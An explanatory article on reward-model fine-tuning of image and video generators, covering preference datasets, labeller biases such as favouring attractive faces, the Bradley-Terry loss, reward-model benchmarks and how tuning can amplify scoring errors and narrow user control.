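# Reward-Model Fine-Tuning of Image, Video and Audio Generators and Its Effect on User Control

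## What it means to control a generator, and where reward training comes in

Reward-model fine-tuning adjusts a generator, a model that produces images, video, sound or 3D objects from a text prompt or other input. Developers first train the generator on a very large collection of captioned examples, which gives them the base model. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer, and adjust the generator until the reward model scores its outputs higher, which gives them the tuned model. The method comes from language modelling, where it helped turn text predictors into chat assistants that follow instructions. Image researchers adopted it around 2023, and it soon reached released products. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) notes that the makers of the image model Stable Diffusion 3 used a close relative of the method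 that skips the separate reward model.

Developers hope this tuning will make outputs look better and match the request more closely. Those are different goals, and a single score can easily fail to distinguish between them.

### From noise to a picture

Most current image and video generators work by diffusion or by flow matching. (A smaller family builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces words.) To train a diffusion model, a developer takes a real picture x, mixes in random noise ε, and has a network guess the noise from the mixture. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, give the mixture at step t as

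x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). The training loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the guess. In a text-to-image model the network also receives the caption, so it learns which pictures go with which words.

Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise. At every step, the network uses the user's prompt to estimate how much of the current image is noise, and the program removes part of that estimate. This repeats until a picture remains. Changing the starting noise produces a different picture from the same prompt, which is where much of a generator's variety comes from. To save computation, many systems work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end. Video generators commonly remove noise from a stretch of frames together, as one block.

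Flow matching achieves the same result with a simpler method. In its simplest version, the developer draws a straight line from noise ε to a picture x, (1 − t)·ε + t·x, and trains the network to predict the direction along it, x − ε. To generate a picture, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted directions.

A prompt is a loose instruction, since thousands of different pictures satisfy "a man waving". Users who need more precision can add a structural input: a pose skeleton that fixes where each joint goes, a depth map that gives the distance of every point from the viewer, a layout of boxes, a reference image of a particular face or product, or a camera path that sets the viewpoint in each frame. These inputs leave far less to interpretation, and a program can often compare them with the output point by point.

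### Why captioned data leaves requests unmet

The prompt "a child's crayon drawing of four cats under a sign that reads FISH" specifies a count, a spatial relation, lettering and an unusual style. Base models have trouble with all of these.

The training loss explains much of this. A picture of five cats differs from a picture of four mainly in one region, and the loss gives the number of cats no special weight. Web captions add to the problem because few people who post a photograph of cats write how many there are. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, make the general point that training optimizes outputs to be likely given the data rather than faithful to the prompt, and that the gap between the two is widest for rare or complicated requests.

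In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how well an early open model, Stable Diffusion v1.5, followed different kinds of prompts. Human labellers approved 70.4% of its images when the prompt specified a colour, 66.9% when it specified a background, and 34.4% when it specified how many objects to show.

Newer models have closed some of this gap. In *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the older open model SDXL scores zero on lettering, while the best model in the table, OpenAI's GPT-4o-1.5, scores 97.4 on lettering and 88.8 on logical reasoning, its weakest category. Models still often fail harder tests. In *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), people checked each element of prompts that combine three to ten elements (objects, attributes, counts, relations). The best models got about 85% of the elements right,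 but no model got more than 35.8% of whole prompts right. This is close to what we would expect if each element independently had an 85% chance of being correct, in which case roughly 38% of such prompts would have no mistakes. Long requests fail mostly because they contain more elements to get wrong, and models have the most trouble with relations, verbs and counts.

Reward training is one way to make a generator follow prompts more closely. Another, which doesn't require training the generator, is to have a language model rewrite the prompt. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested this on 801 deliberately difficult prompts. With the original prompts, the image model GPT-Image-2.5 satisfied every hard requirement in 14.9% of scored tasks. Rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol raised that to 33.0%, so a large part of the failure lay in working out what the picture should contain. Rewriting does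 not help when the generator cannot place objects as described, and on spatial and 3D tasks the score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%.

Another remedy is to generate many outputs and keep the best. As Ma and colleagues note, this works only when the base model already produces good outputs reasonably often. It also requires extra attempts for every request. Reward training instead changes the generator, in the hope that its first attempt will be good more often.

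### The tuning loop

The loop has four steps, and the 2023 experiment by Lee and colleagues shows all of them in a simple form.

1. **Collect comparisons.** Developers have the base model produce several outputs for each prompt and ask people which they prefer. Two outputs with a label for the winner make a preference pair. Lee and colleagues used an easier question, "good" or "bad", on about 27,500 images from 2,700 prompts about counts, colours and backgrounds.
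2. **Train a reward model.** It takes a prompt and an output and returns a number that should be high where people's approval is high.
3. **Tune the generator.** Several algorithms exist for this. Lee and colleagues used one of the simplest, in which images with a higher reward count for more in further training.
4. **Test the result.** Lee and colleagues showed raters images from the base and tuned models side by side, for 120 prompts, with nine raters on each. On half of the comparisons at least seven of the nine chose the tuned model for its match to the prompt. Image quality slipped a little.

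The reward model in step 2 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one, as Liu and colleagues set it out, is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two outputs for the same prompt, A and B, get equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will choose each half the time. If A scores 2 points higher, it predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the difference between the two scores affects the prediction, so a reward of 5 means nothing by itself. Developers can then use the reward model in place of human judgement to rate millions of outputs that no person has looked at.

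It is an imperfect stand-in, and that is the reason for the KL penalty, a training term that keeps the tuned model's outputs close to the base model's. Suppose a developer simply maximised the reward. The ideal solution would be a generator that produces the single highest-scoring picture for each prompt, over and over, including any picture that scores well only through some error in the reward model (the problem known as reward hacking). Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, write the penalised goal as the average reward minus α times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best possible answer then has an exact form:

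tuned probability of x ∝ base probability of x · e^(r(x)/α)

The smaller the constant α, the more strongly the reward affects the tuned model. Say the base model is equally likely to draw four cats or five, and the four-cat picture scores one point higher. With α = 1, the ideal tuned model prefers four cats by 2.7 to 1. With α = 0.1, it prefers them by about 22,000 to 1, so it almost never draws five. Under this objective, tuning can only shift probability among outputs the base model could already produce, because an output with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

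Developers often care about several qualities and combine a reward for each into a composite reward, usually a weighted sum. The weights determine how much a gain in one quality can make up for a loss in another, and this trade-off can go against the user. For example, if a user asks for four cats, the composite reward might give appearance and cat count a weight of 0.5 each. An attractive picture of five cats that scores 0.9 for appearance and 0.5 for nearly matching the count gets a total of 0.70. A plain picture of four cats that scores 0.3 for appearance and 1.0 for count gets 0.65, so it ranks lower despite having the correct number of cats.

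A reward model trained on general preferences has a hidden version of the same problem. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) observe in *GenEval* that such models combine aesthetics, realism and match to the prompt into one score. The weight of each factor depends on what the labellers happened to care about, and nobody chose it deliberately.

### Three measures of control

Controllability is how reliably a user gets what they asked for. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, a generator that can tell "a brown dog and a black cat" from "a black dog and a brown cat", and draw either on request, gives its user more control than one that mixes them up. A fuller account needs three separate measures.

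Prompt compliance is whether the output contains what the words state. A baker who orders a poster reading OPEN SUNDAY and receives OPEN SUNADY has a compliance failure. Two common benchmarks measure it for images:

- **GenEval** uses an object detector and a colour classifier to check 553 short prompts for objects, counts, colours and positions.
- **UniGenBench** (now UniGenBench++) uses a large multimodal model to mark 600 more varied prompts on 10 dimensions and 27 sub-dimensions, among them lettering, grammar and logical reasoning.

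GenEval scores now need to be read with care, because the detector that checks the images dates from a time when generated images looked different, and it rejects many correct ones. Human judges in the study by Kamath and colleagues passed 93.1% of the images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while GenEval passed 75.4%. *EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method for improving compliance at generation time, also reports a GPT-5.5 audit in which 190 of 227 images that GenEval had failed were found to meet the requirements. The audit is weaker evidence than the human study because it relies on another model's judgement.

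Condition fidelity is whether the output matches a structural input, such as a pose or depth map. If an animator supplies a stick figure with its left arm raised, the dancer in the clip should raise the left arm to the same height. *VBench* (2023) scores videos on 16 dimensions under two headings, Video Quality and Video-Condition Consistency, so that smooth motion cannot make up for ignoring the instructions. However, the original benchmark uses the text prompt as the condition. To test fidelity to a pose or depth map, researchers can run a pose or depth estimator on the output and compare the result with the user's input.

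The third measure, range, is the variety a generator can still produce, including unusual outputs when a user wants them. If a novelist asks for ten portraits of a lighthouse keeper and gets the same white-bearded man ten times, the generator's range is narrow. None of these benchmarks measures how much outputs for the same prompt differ, so a model can lose range without any change in its published results.

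Compliance, condition fidelity and range can move in opposite directions on a single request. In the example of the crayon drawing of four cats, the user might add a layout box that puts the FISH sign in the top left corner. The base model might draw three or five cats and misspell the sign, but put it in the correct corner and compose every attempt differently. After tuning, compliance improves because the model draws four cats and spells FISH correctly. Condition fidelity falls because the model now centres the sign, having been tuned on the ratings of labellers who liked balanced compositions. Range also falls, with twenty attempts giving nearly the same picture.

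How much people like the picture is a fourth quantity. If the tuned model's cats had tidy outlines and glowing colours, most viewers might choose them over a clumsy scrawl that met every one of the user's requirements. Some scoring tools measure liking without taking the prompt as input. The LAION aesthetic predictor, as *ReNO* (2024) explains, is one of these, so it gives a picture of five cats the same score whether the user asked for four or five. People can also confuse how much they like a picture with how well it matches the prompt, so Kamath and colleagues asked their annotators about image quality separately.

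A model can follow prompts better than another and still score lower on aesthetics, as figures from Hu and colleagues show. GPT-6 Astra, a coding model that draws by writing a web page, met every hard requirement on 40.5% of their tasks and got an aesthetic score of 4.61 out of 10. GPT-Image-2.5 met every requirement on only 14.9% but scored 5.51. The aesthetic scores come from GPT-4.1 rather than people, and it is unusual to compare an image generator with a model that draws with code. Models that do well on the study's prompts also tend to rank high in public arenas where people vote for the image they prefer. There are exceptions, such as Nano Banana Pro, which led the image models on compliance but ranked near the middle in the arenas.

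That correlation offers limited reassurance about reward tuning because it compares models from different developers, and a developer with more data and computing power will tend to do better on both measures. Reward tuning instead trains one model to raise one score. When does a higher score mean that the generator follows its user more closely, and when does it mean that average taste or a flaw in the score has overridden the request?

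## Collecting preference data: who is asked, and what they are asked

A reward model learns what "better" means from recorded choices, so it will struggle to learn anything those choices leave out. A developer collecting them must decide where the prompts come from, which outputs to show, who labels them, what to ask, and how to handle disagreements between labellers. Three datasets from 2023 set the pattern: Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward's data and the second version of the Human Preference Dataset (HPD v2). Newer collections have overtaken them, mainly HPD v3 for overall choices and VisionReward for judgements on separate criteria.

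### Prompts and outputs

For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a web application where anyone could write a prompt and generate images. It showed two images, the user clicked the better one or declared a tie, and a new image replaced the loser, until the user changed the prompt. By the time the paper came out, the application had gathered 968,965 judgements from 6,394 people. The prompts came from people who wanted the pictures, whereas researchers had mostly been testing generators on captions of everyday photographs, which are a poor guide to what users ask for.

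*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also used real prompts, taking 10,000 dissimilar ones from DiffusionDB, a public collection of user prompts, with four to nine images for each. HPD v2 combines DiffusionDB prompts with photo captions, after ChatGPT had cleaned up the wording. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) kept those prompts for HPD v3 and added two more sources: captions that a vision-language model wrote for photographs, and prompts from users of the commercial generator Midjourney. A caption written for an existing photograph is probably tidier than what a person types, and there is no user who wanted the picture and can say whether it came out right.

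The choice of outputs limits what a reward model can learn from the labels. Pick-a-Pic's images come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of SDXL, which are poor at rendering text. If both images in a pair misspell a sign, neither choice rewards correct spelling.

HPD v3 covers 16 generators and adds 57,759 photographs to represent the top of the quality range. Ma, Shui and colleagues kept only the top 10% of photographs in each category by aesthetic score. They trained their own scorer because the usual open-source one strongly favoured oil paintings. The dataset's examples of excellent images had therefore been selected for their aesthetics before any labeller saw them.

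### Users or hired labellers

In Pick-a-Pic, the person judging the images also wrote the prompt, so they know what they wanted, including anything the prompt left out. Kirstain et al. tested how well outsiders could infer this by asking friends and colleagues to predict the users' choices. The outsiders scored 68.0%, not much better than the 56.8% expected from random guessing (the scoring gives half credit for some ties).

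Kirstain and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and had to ban those who clicked implausibly fast or ran several copies of the application at once.

Xu, Liu and colleagues hired labellers through an annotation company, trained them, and had inspectors check every annotation. This produced 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts in two months. The labellers ranked images, and a ranking of n images without ties gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so nine images give 36. Despite the training and checks, two trained labellers agreed on only 65.3% of pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other on 71.2%.

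HPD v2 and v3 also rely mainly on hired labellers, with several people judging the same images. HPD v2 contains 798,090 choices, made between 433,760 pairs of images according to *BalancedDPO* (2025). Ma, Shui and colleagues give about the same figure, but as the number of individual images.

### One question or many

Suppose a user asks for "a watercolour of a red bicycle against a blue door on a grey day". Image A has the red bicycle, the blue door and the grey light, but the wheels are wobbly. Image B is an elegant painting of an orange bicycle in evening sunshine. Five labellers might answer like this:

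| Question | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer overall? | 2 | 3 |
| Which matches the prompt better? | 5 | 0 |
| Which is better drawn? | 0 | 5 |
| Which has more pleasing colour and light? | 1 | 4 |

A reward model trained on only the first row learns that B beat A by three votes to two, but not that B won despite having the wrong colour and weather. If attractive pictures often win this way, the model will learn to reward sunshine even when the user asked for a grey day. A developer who has all four rows can choose to prioritise matching the prompt.

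The question about overall preference also varies between datasets. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that Pick-a-Pic told users to click the image they "personally prefer". HPD's instructions mix personal aesthetic appeal, match to the text and image quality. The HPD v3 guideline lists detail, artistry and aesthetics among the things to weigh, and includes the warning "do not only consider the text and image correlation". A labeller following it could therefore choose the image that matches the prompt less well because it looks better.

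ImageReward's labellers rated each image for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the set. They followed a written guide on how to trade off these criteria when they conflicted. For RichHF-18K, a 2024 dataset of 18,000 images, labellers scored each image on four dimensions and also marked the regions where something was wrong. Unlike an overall vote, these marks show which part of an image is at fault, such as the left hand in a portrait.

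In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) split the judgement into the most parts. They took 16,000 images from each of the three 2023 datasets and wrote 61 yes/no questions under five headings: alignment, composition, quality, fidelity, and safety and emotion. Labellers answer most of the questions by placing the image on a scale. The clarity scale, for example, has five steps from "very clear" to "completely blurry", and one placement answers four questions (whether the image is very clear, is clear, avoids being blurry, and avoids being completely blurry). The 3 million answers therefore come from far fewer separate judgements, at most 18 per image.

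Splitting a scale into several questions also inflates the reported consistency between labellers, which is 89.29%. Two people who differ by one step on the clarity scale still agree on three of its four questions, so this figure isn't comparable with ImageReward's 65.3%.

To turn the answers into a reward, Xu, Huang and colleagues fitted a weight for each question to 44,000 overall choices from HPD v2 and ImageReward's data, and set negative weights to zero. The question of whether the image shows what the prompt describes has a weight of 2.354, more than all the other weights combined (about 2.24). The next largest weight is 0.583, for "Is the image not empty?". For images, an automatic tool called VQAScore answers the prompt question instead of human labellers.

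A checklist can still favour one aesthetic over others. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* against aligning generators to one universal aesthetic, object that VisionReward puts too much emphasis on brightness, positivity and prominent subjects. Its published weights give 0.077 for colours that are not dark, 0.051 for a very positive emotional response and 0.131 for a prominent main subject. These are small compared with the effect of clearly failing to match the prompt. But when two images match the prompt about equally well, the small items decide which scores higher, and an image of a bleak, empty beach at night would lose points on several of them even if the user had asked for it.

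| Dataset | Size | Labellers | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic (2023) | 968,965 judgements at publication | Users who wrote the prompts | Chose the image they preferred, or a tie |
| ImageReward's data (2023) | 136,892 pairs | Trained, hired labellers | Rated on three criteria, then ranked |
| HPD v2 (2023) | 798,090 choices | Hired labellers | Ranked by appeal, match and quality together |
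| RichHF-18K (2024) | 18,000 images | Annotators | Marked faulty regions, scored four dimensions |
| VisionReward, images (2024) | 48,000 images, 3 million answers | Trained, hired labellers | Graded up to 18 qualities, giving 61 yes/no answers |
| HPD v3 (2025) | 1.17 million pairs | Hired labellers who passed a test, plus Midjourney users | Chose one image overall |

The older datasets are still in use. *FestDPO* (2026), a tuning method, uses Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2 in its experiments. The same datasets make up nearly half of the training pairs for HPSv3, the reward model released with HPD v3.

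### What happens to disagreement

Ma, Shui and colleagues treat agreement among labellers as a sign of good data, and report an average of 76.5% for HPD v3, against 59.9% for HPD v2. Some of that rise may come from easier pairs, since HPD v3 includes polished photographs and images from recent generators alongside images from models as old as Stable Diffusion 1.1.

Guo and colleagues argue that HPSv3's data collection throws away disagreement, which is where unconventional taste would show up. They point out that 88.95% of its annotators were aged 18 to 40, that annotators had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists before taking part, and that only image pairs above 95% confidence went into training.

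The first two points match what Ma, Shui and colleagues report. They present the age profile as an advantage, saying it captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". For the entry test, 20 professional artists labelled 600 pairs, and candidates had to get at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs right, or 80%, which was also the artists' own rate of agreement.

HPSv3 trained on about 1,522,000 pairs, but only 652,000 of them (43%) had to meet a 95% confidence threshold. A filtering model selected another 250,000 from HPD v2. The remaining 620,000 came from random samples of Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward's data and from choices by Midjourney users, and no agreement threshold was reported for them. A pair's confidence score can also be higher than the share of labellers who agreed. In one published example, eight out of nine labellers agreed (88.9%) and the pair had a confidence score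 of 0.98.

The filter still reduces labelling errors in the pairs it covers. If each labeller picks the truly better image 80% of the time, a single labeller is wrong on 20% of pairs, while a majority vote of nine is wrong on about 2%. Requiring near-unanimity reduces the errors further.

Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 80% of people prefer a bright version of a picture and 20% a muted one. The votes look exactly the same. If a pair is kept only when at least eight of nine labellers agree, this one is kept about 44% of the time, and practically always with the label "bright". A reward model trained on every vote could learn that a fifth of people disagree, but in the filtered data everyone appears to prefer the bright version. Pairs that divide people evenly are kept only 4% of the time, so the reward model is hardly ever trained on them.

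Filtering therefore suits questions with a right answer, such as whether a hand has five fingers, but not matters of taste. An overall vote combines the two, so filtering it removes minority preferences along with mistakes. If developers asked separate questions, they could filter only the factual answers. They could also fit a separate reward to each person instead of pooling everyone's votes. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does this for the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded pairs, using the dataset's anonymous user identifiers.

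### Attractive faces

Filtering can't help at all with a bias that most labellers share. Mannering and colleagues found one in how people judge pictures of faces.

The study recruited 51 people online and kept 47 after exclusions. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. One version of the instructions asked for a ranking by "image fidelity/quality", and the other by "aesthetic preference". Participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. After ranking, they rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

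The main test used only the two real photographs in each set, so that flaws in generated images couldn't explain the result. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the photograph of the person they found more attractive, whether asked about aesthetics (p = 0.0006) or fidelity (p = 0.0018). The effect was stronger for aesthetics (p = 0.028). Trustworthy-looking faces also ranked higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiar faces did not. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the rating.

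Reward models trained on human choices show a similar pattern. Mannering and colleagues took 100 face images and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes one at a time, which gave 16,000 images. They measured how closely each reward model's score followed the strength of each edit. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of any attribute for four of the five preference models: HPSv2.1 (0.68), HPSv3 (0.52), MPS (0.49) and PickScore (0.64), which Kirstain and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic. It was not in the top five for either of two comparison models with no preference training, although one of them, CLIP, was the starting point for several of the preference models.

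Edits can change more than intended, so the researchers also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3. The correlation between its scores and attractiveness was weaker for these, at 0.35, but appeared in both photo collections.

Optimizing an image for such a score can override what the user asked for. Mannering and colleagues gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. Predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. They could reduce the reward's correlation with attractiveness by subtracting an attractiveness term from it. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

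Public leaderboards use the same kind of vote, so the bias could affect them too. To test this, the researchers replayed their participants' choices as 10,000 simulated tournaments with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A team of attractive generated faces finished about 124 points ahead of a team of less attractive real ones, equivalent to winning roughly two matches in three. When the real faces were the more attractive team, they led by only about 12 points, but their advantage in attractiveness was also much smaller (10 points on the rating scale, against 34). Because the match-ups were constructed, the results show that the bias could distort a leaderboard, but not how much it distorts any existing one.

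The fifth preference model, ImageReward, was the least affected. Attractiveness ranked fourth among its correlations, at 0.30, and the link disappeared when each image had its own detailed caption. Mannering and colleagues suggest that the labelling instructions are the reason. ImageReward's labellers ranked images by alignment, fidelity and harmlessness rather than personal taste. They also rated each image before ranking, which may have made them look longer and think about quality. The experiment with the two wordings supports this explanation, since asking about fidelity reduced the bias.

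The bias did not disappear, however, and ImageReward differs from the others in more than its instructions. It uses a different underlying network, BLIP, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because HPSv3 isn't built on CLIP either and still shows the bias. ImageReward's scores also follow facial edits less closely in general, with no correlation above 0.39 in absolute value. To isolate the effect of the instructions, someone would have to collect labels for the same images under both sets and train the same reward model on each.

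## Training a reward model and checking it before use

Developers train a reward model by fitting one scoring function to many thousands of preference pairs.

### The pairwise loss

The Bradley-Terry formula follows from giving each output a positive strength, s. The probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength, s_A / (s_A + s_B), so an output three times as strong as its rival wins three times in four. A neural network can produce negative numbers, so developers treat what it produces as a score r and set s = e^r, which is always positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives

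P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e^−x). Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which for each pair means minimising

loss = −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser)

| Winner's lead in score | Predicted chance that it wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
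| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The slope of the loss determines how much each pair changes the scores. Its magnitude is 0.27 when the network scores the preferred output 1 point higher than the other, and 0.88 when it scores the preferred output 2 points lower. Most of the correction therefore comes from pairs the network gets wrong, and a mislabelled pair has as much effect as a correctly labelled one with the same score difference.

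In the earlier example where 80% of people prefer the bright version of a picture, the average loss is lowest when the bright version's score leads by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 80%. Once filtering removes the minority's votes, the loss keeps falling however large the lead grows.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves it unchanged. A portrait that scores 5 is therefore not necessarily better than a street scene that scores 3. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest attainable reward also differs from prompt to prompt. These differences do no harm if the tuning method compares outputs only with others for the same prompt, because *Read It Back* (2026) points out that any term they all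 share cancels.

### Ways to produce a score

PickScore and HPSv2 (the scorer trained on HPD v2) start from CLIP, a network that turns the image and the caption into separate lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. Such networks are known to treat a caption as a bag of words, so "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid" can get similar scores. ImageReward starts from BLIP, which relates the caption's words to features of the image before producing a score. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) says that ImageReward's score emphasises the match to the prompt more than PickScore's does, and attributes this to ImageReward's labelling criteria. According to *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025), CLIP and BLIP also tend to give good images lower scores when they contain details the prompt doesn't mention, a bias that comes from their original training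 on captions.

HPSv3 uses a vision-language model to process the prompt and image together, and a small network called a score head to convert the model's internal features into a score. The score head outputs an average and a spread, which describe a range of plausible scores. When the spread is wide, the predicted probability that people prefer one image to another moves towards 50%, and a wrong label affects training less.

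The choice of starting model matters much more than the uncertainty-aware loss. Ma, Shui and colleagues trained several versions under the same conditions. On the HPD v3 test set, the version built on CLIP scored 63.5%, the one built on a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters scored 66.3%, and the one built on a vision-language model with 7 billion scored 76.9%. Replacing the uncertainty-aware loss with the ordinary one lowered the score by only 0.6 points.

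A reward model can also be built from an image generator. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a score head to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, on the theory that a network that can generate a scene must represent what belongs in it.

A vision-language model can also produce a score without an added scoring head. VQAScore queries the model on whether the image shows what the prompt describes, and uses the probability that the model's next word is "Yes" as the score. This requires no preference labels. *Read It Back* instead measures how probable the prompt's words are given the image. If the prompt is for two cats and the picture has five, the word "two" should become less probable.

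Developers can also train the "Yes" probability on preference pairs. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, found that this preserved most of the model's ability to read images but was about 2 points less accurate than a score head at predicting preferences. The lower accuracy may be partly because their version puts the difference between two probabilities into the pairwise loss. That difference can't exceed 1, so the model can never predict a choice with more than 73% confidence.

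Another option is to show a model both images and ask which is better. This helps when the images are similar. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that HPSv2 and UnifiedReward, a scorer for several media, often give nearly identical scores to similar images for one prompt. Some tuning methods then subtract the group's average from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies tiny gaps. For example, scores of 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304 become the same values as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

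The verdict of a direct comparison can flip when the two images swap places, and *Think Before You Score* (2026) warns that such flips could give the generator contradictory feedback about the same pair. Direct comparison also requires more evaluations, since covering every pair in a group of 16 images takes 120 comparisons, while scoring each image separately takes only 16 scores.

### Checker rewards

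A checker reward comes from a tool that tests a stated requirement. For the crayon drawing of four cats under a sign that reads FISH, a developer could use any of these:

| Checker | What it verifies | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector | There are four cats, with a sign above them | The crayon style, the spelling, the mood |
| Text reader | The sign reads FISH | Everything except the lettering |
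| Question-answering model | Whatever the developer asks, such as "Is this a crayon drawing?" | Whatever the developer doesn't ask |

Checkers avoid the main weakness of an overall vote, because attractive colours can't make up for a missing cat. But they can be wrong about whether an image meets the requirement. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) scored two images for "a photo of a bird above a scissors" with the object detector Grounding DINO and with a multimodal model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Grounding DINO gave both images 1.0, and the multimodal model gave both 0.0.

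Partial credit also needs care. If the reward is the share of letters that a text reader finds in the right place, the poster that reads OPEN SUNADY earns 0.8, even though the baker can't use it.

### What held-out accuracy measures

Developers usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy. They test it on preference pairs it was not trained on and count how often it gives the higher score to the output people chose, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

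Because the labels are noisy, the best possible accuracy is well below 100%. ImageReward's trained labellers agreed with each other on 65.3% of pairs. If each labeller independently picks the right image with the same probability a, two labellers agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so a is about 0.78. On this rough estimate, a perfect reward model would match a single labeller 78% of the time, so HPSv3's 66.8% on the ImageReward test set should be compared with 78% rather than 100%.

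Ties can change the result even more. Xu, Huang and colleagues had people rate 500 pairs of images on a scale that allowed "no preference", then scored each judge with and without ties. Google's Gemini scored 27.4% with ties counted and 55.1% with ties dropped, because so many of its verdicts were ties. VisionReward's score rose from 51.8% to 59.5%.

Many test sets also contain images from older generators. PickScore scores 79.8% on the HPD v2 test set but 65.6% on HPD v3, which includes images from newer models. HPSv3 drops less, from 85.4% to 76.9%, but it was trained on HPD v3 data, which gave it an advantage on that test set. Published scores may also not be reproducible. Ma, Shui and colleagues report 72.8% for HPSv3 on Pick-a-Pic's test set, but Yang and colleagues got 65.1% when they ran the released model with the official procedure. That score would put HPSv3 behind PickScore, which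 gets 70.5%.

The most demanding recent test is *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), which uses difficult prompts and images from generators such as GPT-Image-1 and Imagen 4. Its text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs, each labelled by three professional annotators. Judge models that compare two images directly receive every pair in both orders.

| Judge | How it judges | Accuracy |
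|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Compares the two images | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 | Compares the two images | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Compares the two images | 64.1% |
| HPSv3 | Vision-language model with a score head | 60.2% |
| PickScore | CLIP-based scorer | 58.6% |
| VQAScore | Probability of "Yes" | 58.3% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP-based scorer | 54.7% |
| ImageReward | BLIP-based scorer | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Compares the two images | 50.4% |

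A model's accuracy depends on how its judgement is obtained. Qwen2.5-VL-7B does no better than guessing when asked to compare two images, but it reaches 58.3% in this test when VQAScore uses its probability of answering "Yes". Progress among the top models may have slowed, since *RubricRM* (2026), which uses the same test, lists the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.4% too.

These figures come from pairs that the researchers filtered twice. They first discarded pairs on which nine AI judges almost all agreed, which made the test harder. They then discarded pairs on which people were divided or unsure, which is why the human annotators agree 95.3% of the time. GPT-5 was one of the nine judges and Gemini 3 Pro was not, so the first filter may have removed more of GPT-5's easy successes.

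Results on pairs of images from the same generator are the most relevant to reward tuning, because the reward model compares such images during tuning. Gemini 3 Pro scores 79.7% when the images come from different generators but 70.4% when they come from the same one. Qwen3-VL-32B drops from 71.0% to 59.1%.

### Why an accurate score can still fail

Accuracy does predict how well a judge chooses among finished outputs. When Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues had seven judges each pick the best of eight outputs, the judges with higher benchmark scores tended to pick better ones (correlations above 0.8). However, picking from eight outputs leaves the generator unchanged and optimizes the judge's score only weakly.

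Tuning can greatly amplify reward-model errors that barely affect a held-out test. Suppose a reward model is right about everything except a strange texture that appears in one output in 10,000, to which it gives 5 extra points. The error would hardly change the test score, since the texture affects about one pair in 5,000. But the ideal solution with a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/α). With α = 0.5 and all other outputs scoring the same, the texture becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to the rest and appears in 69% of the tuned model's outputs.

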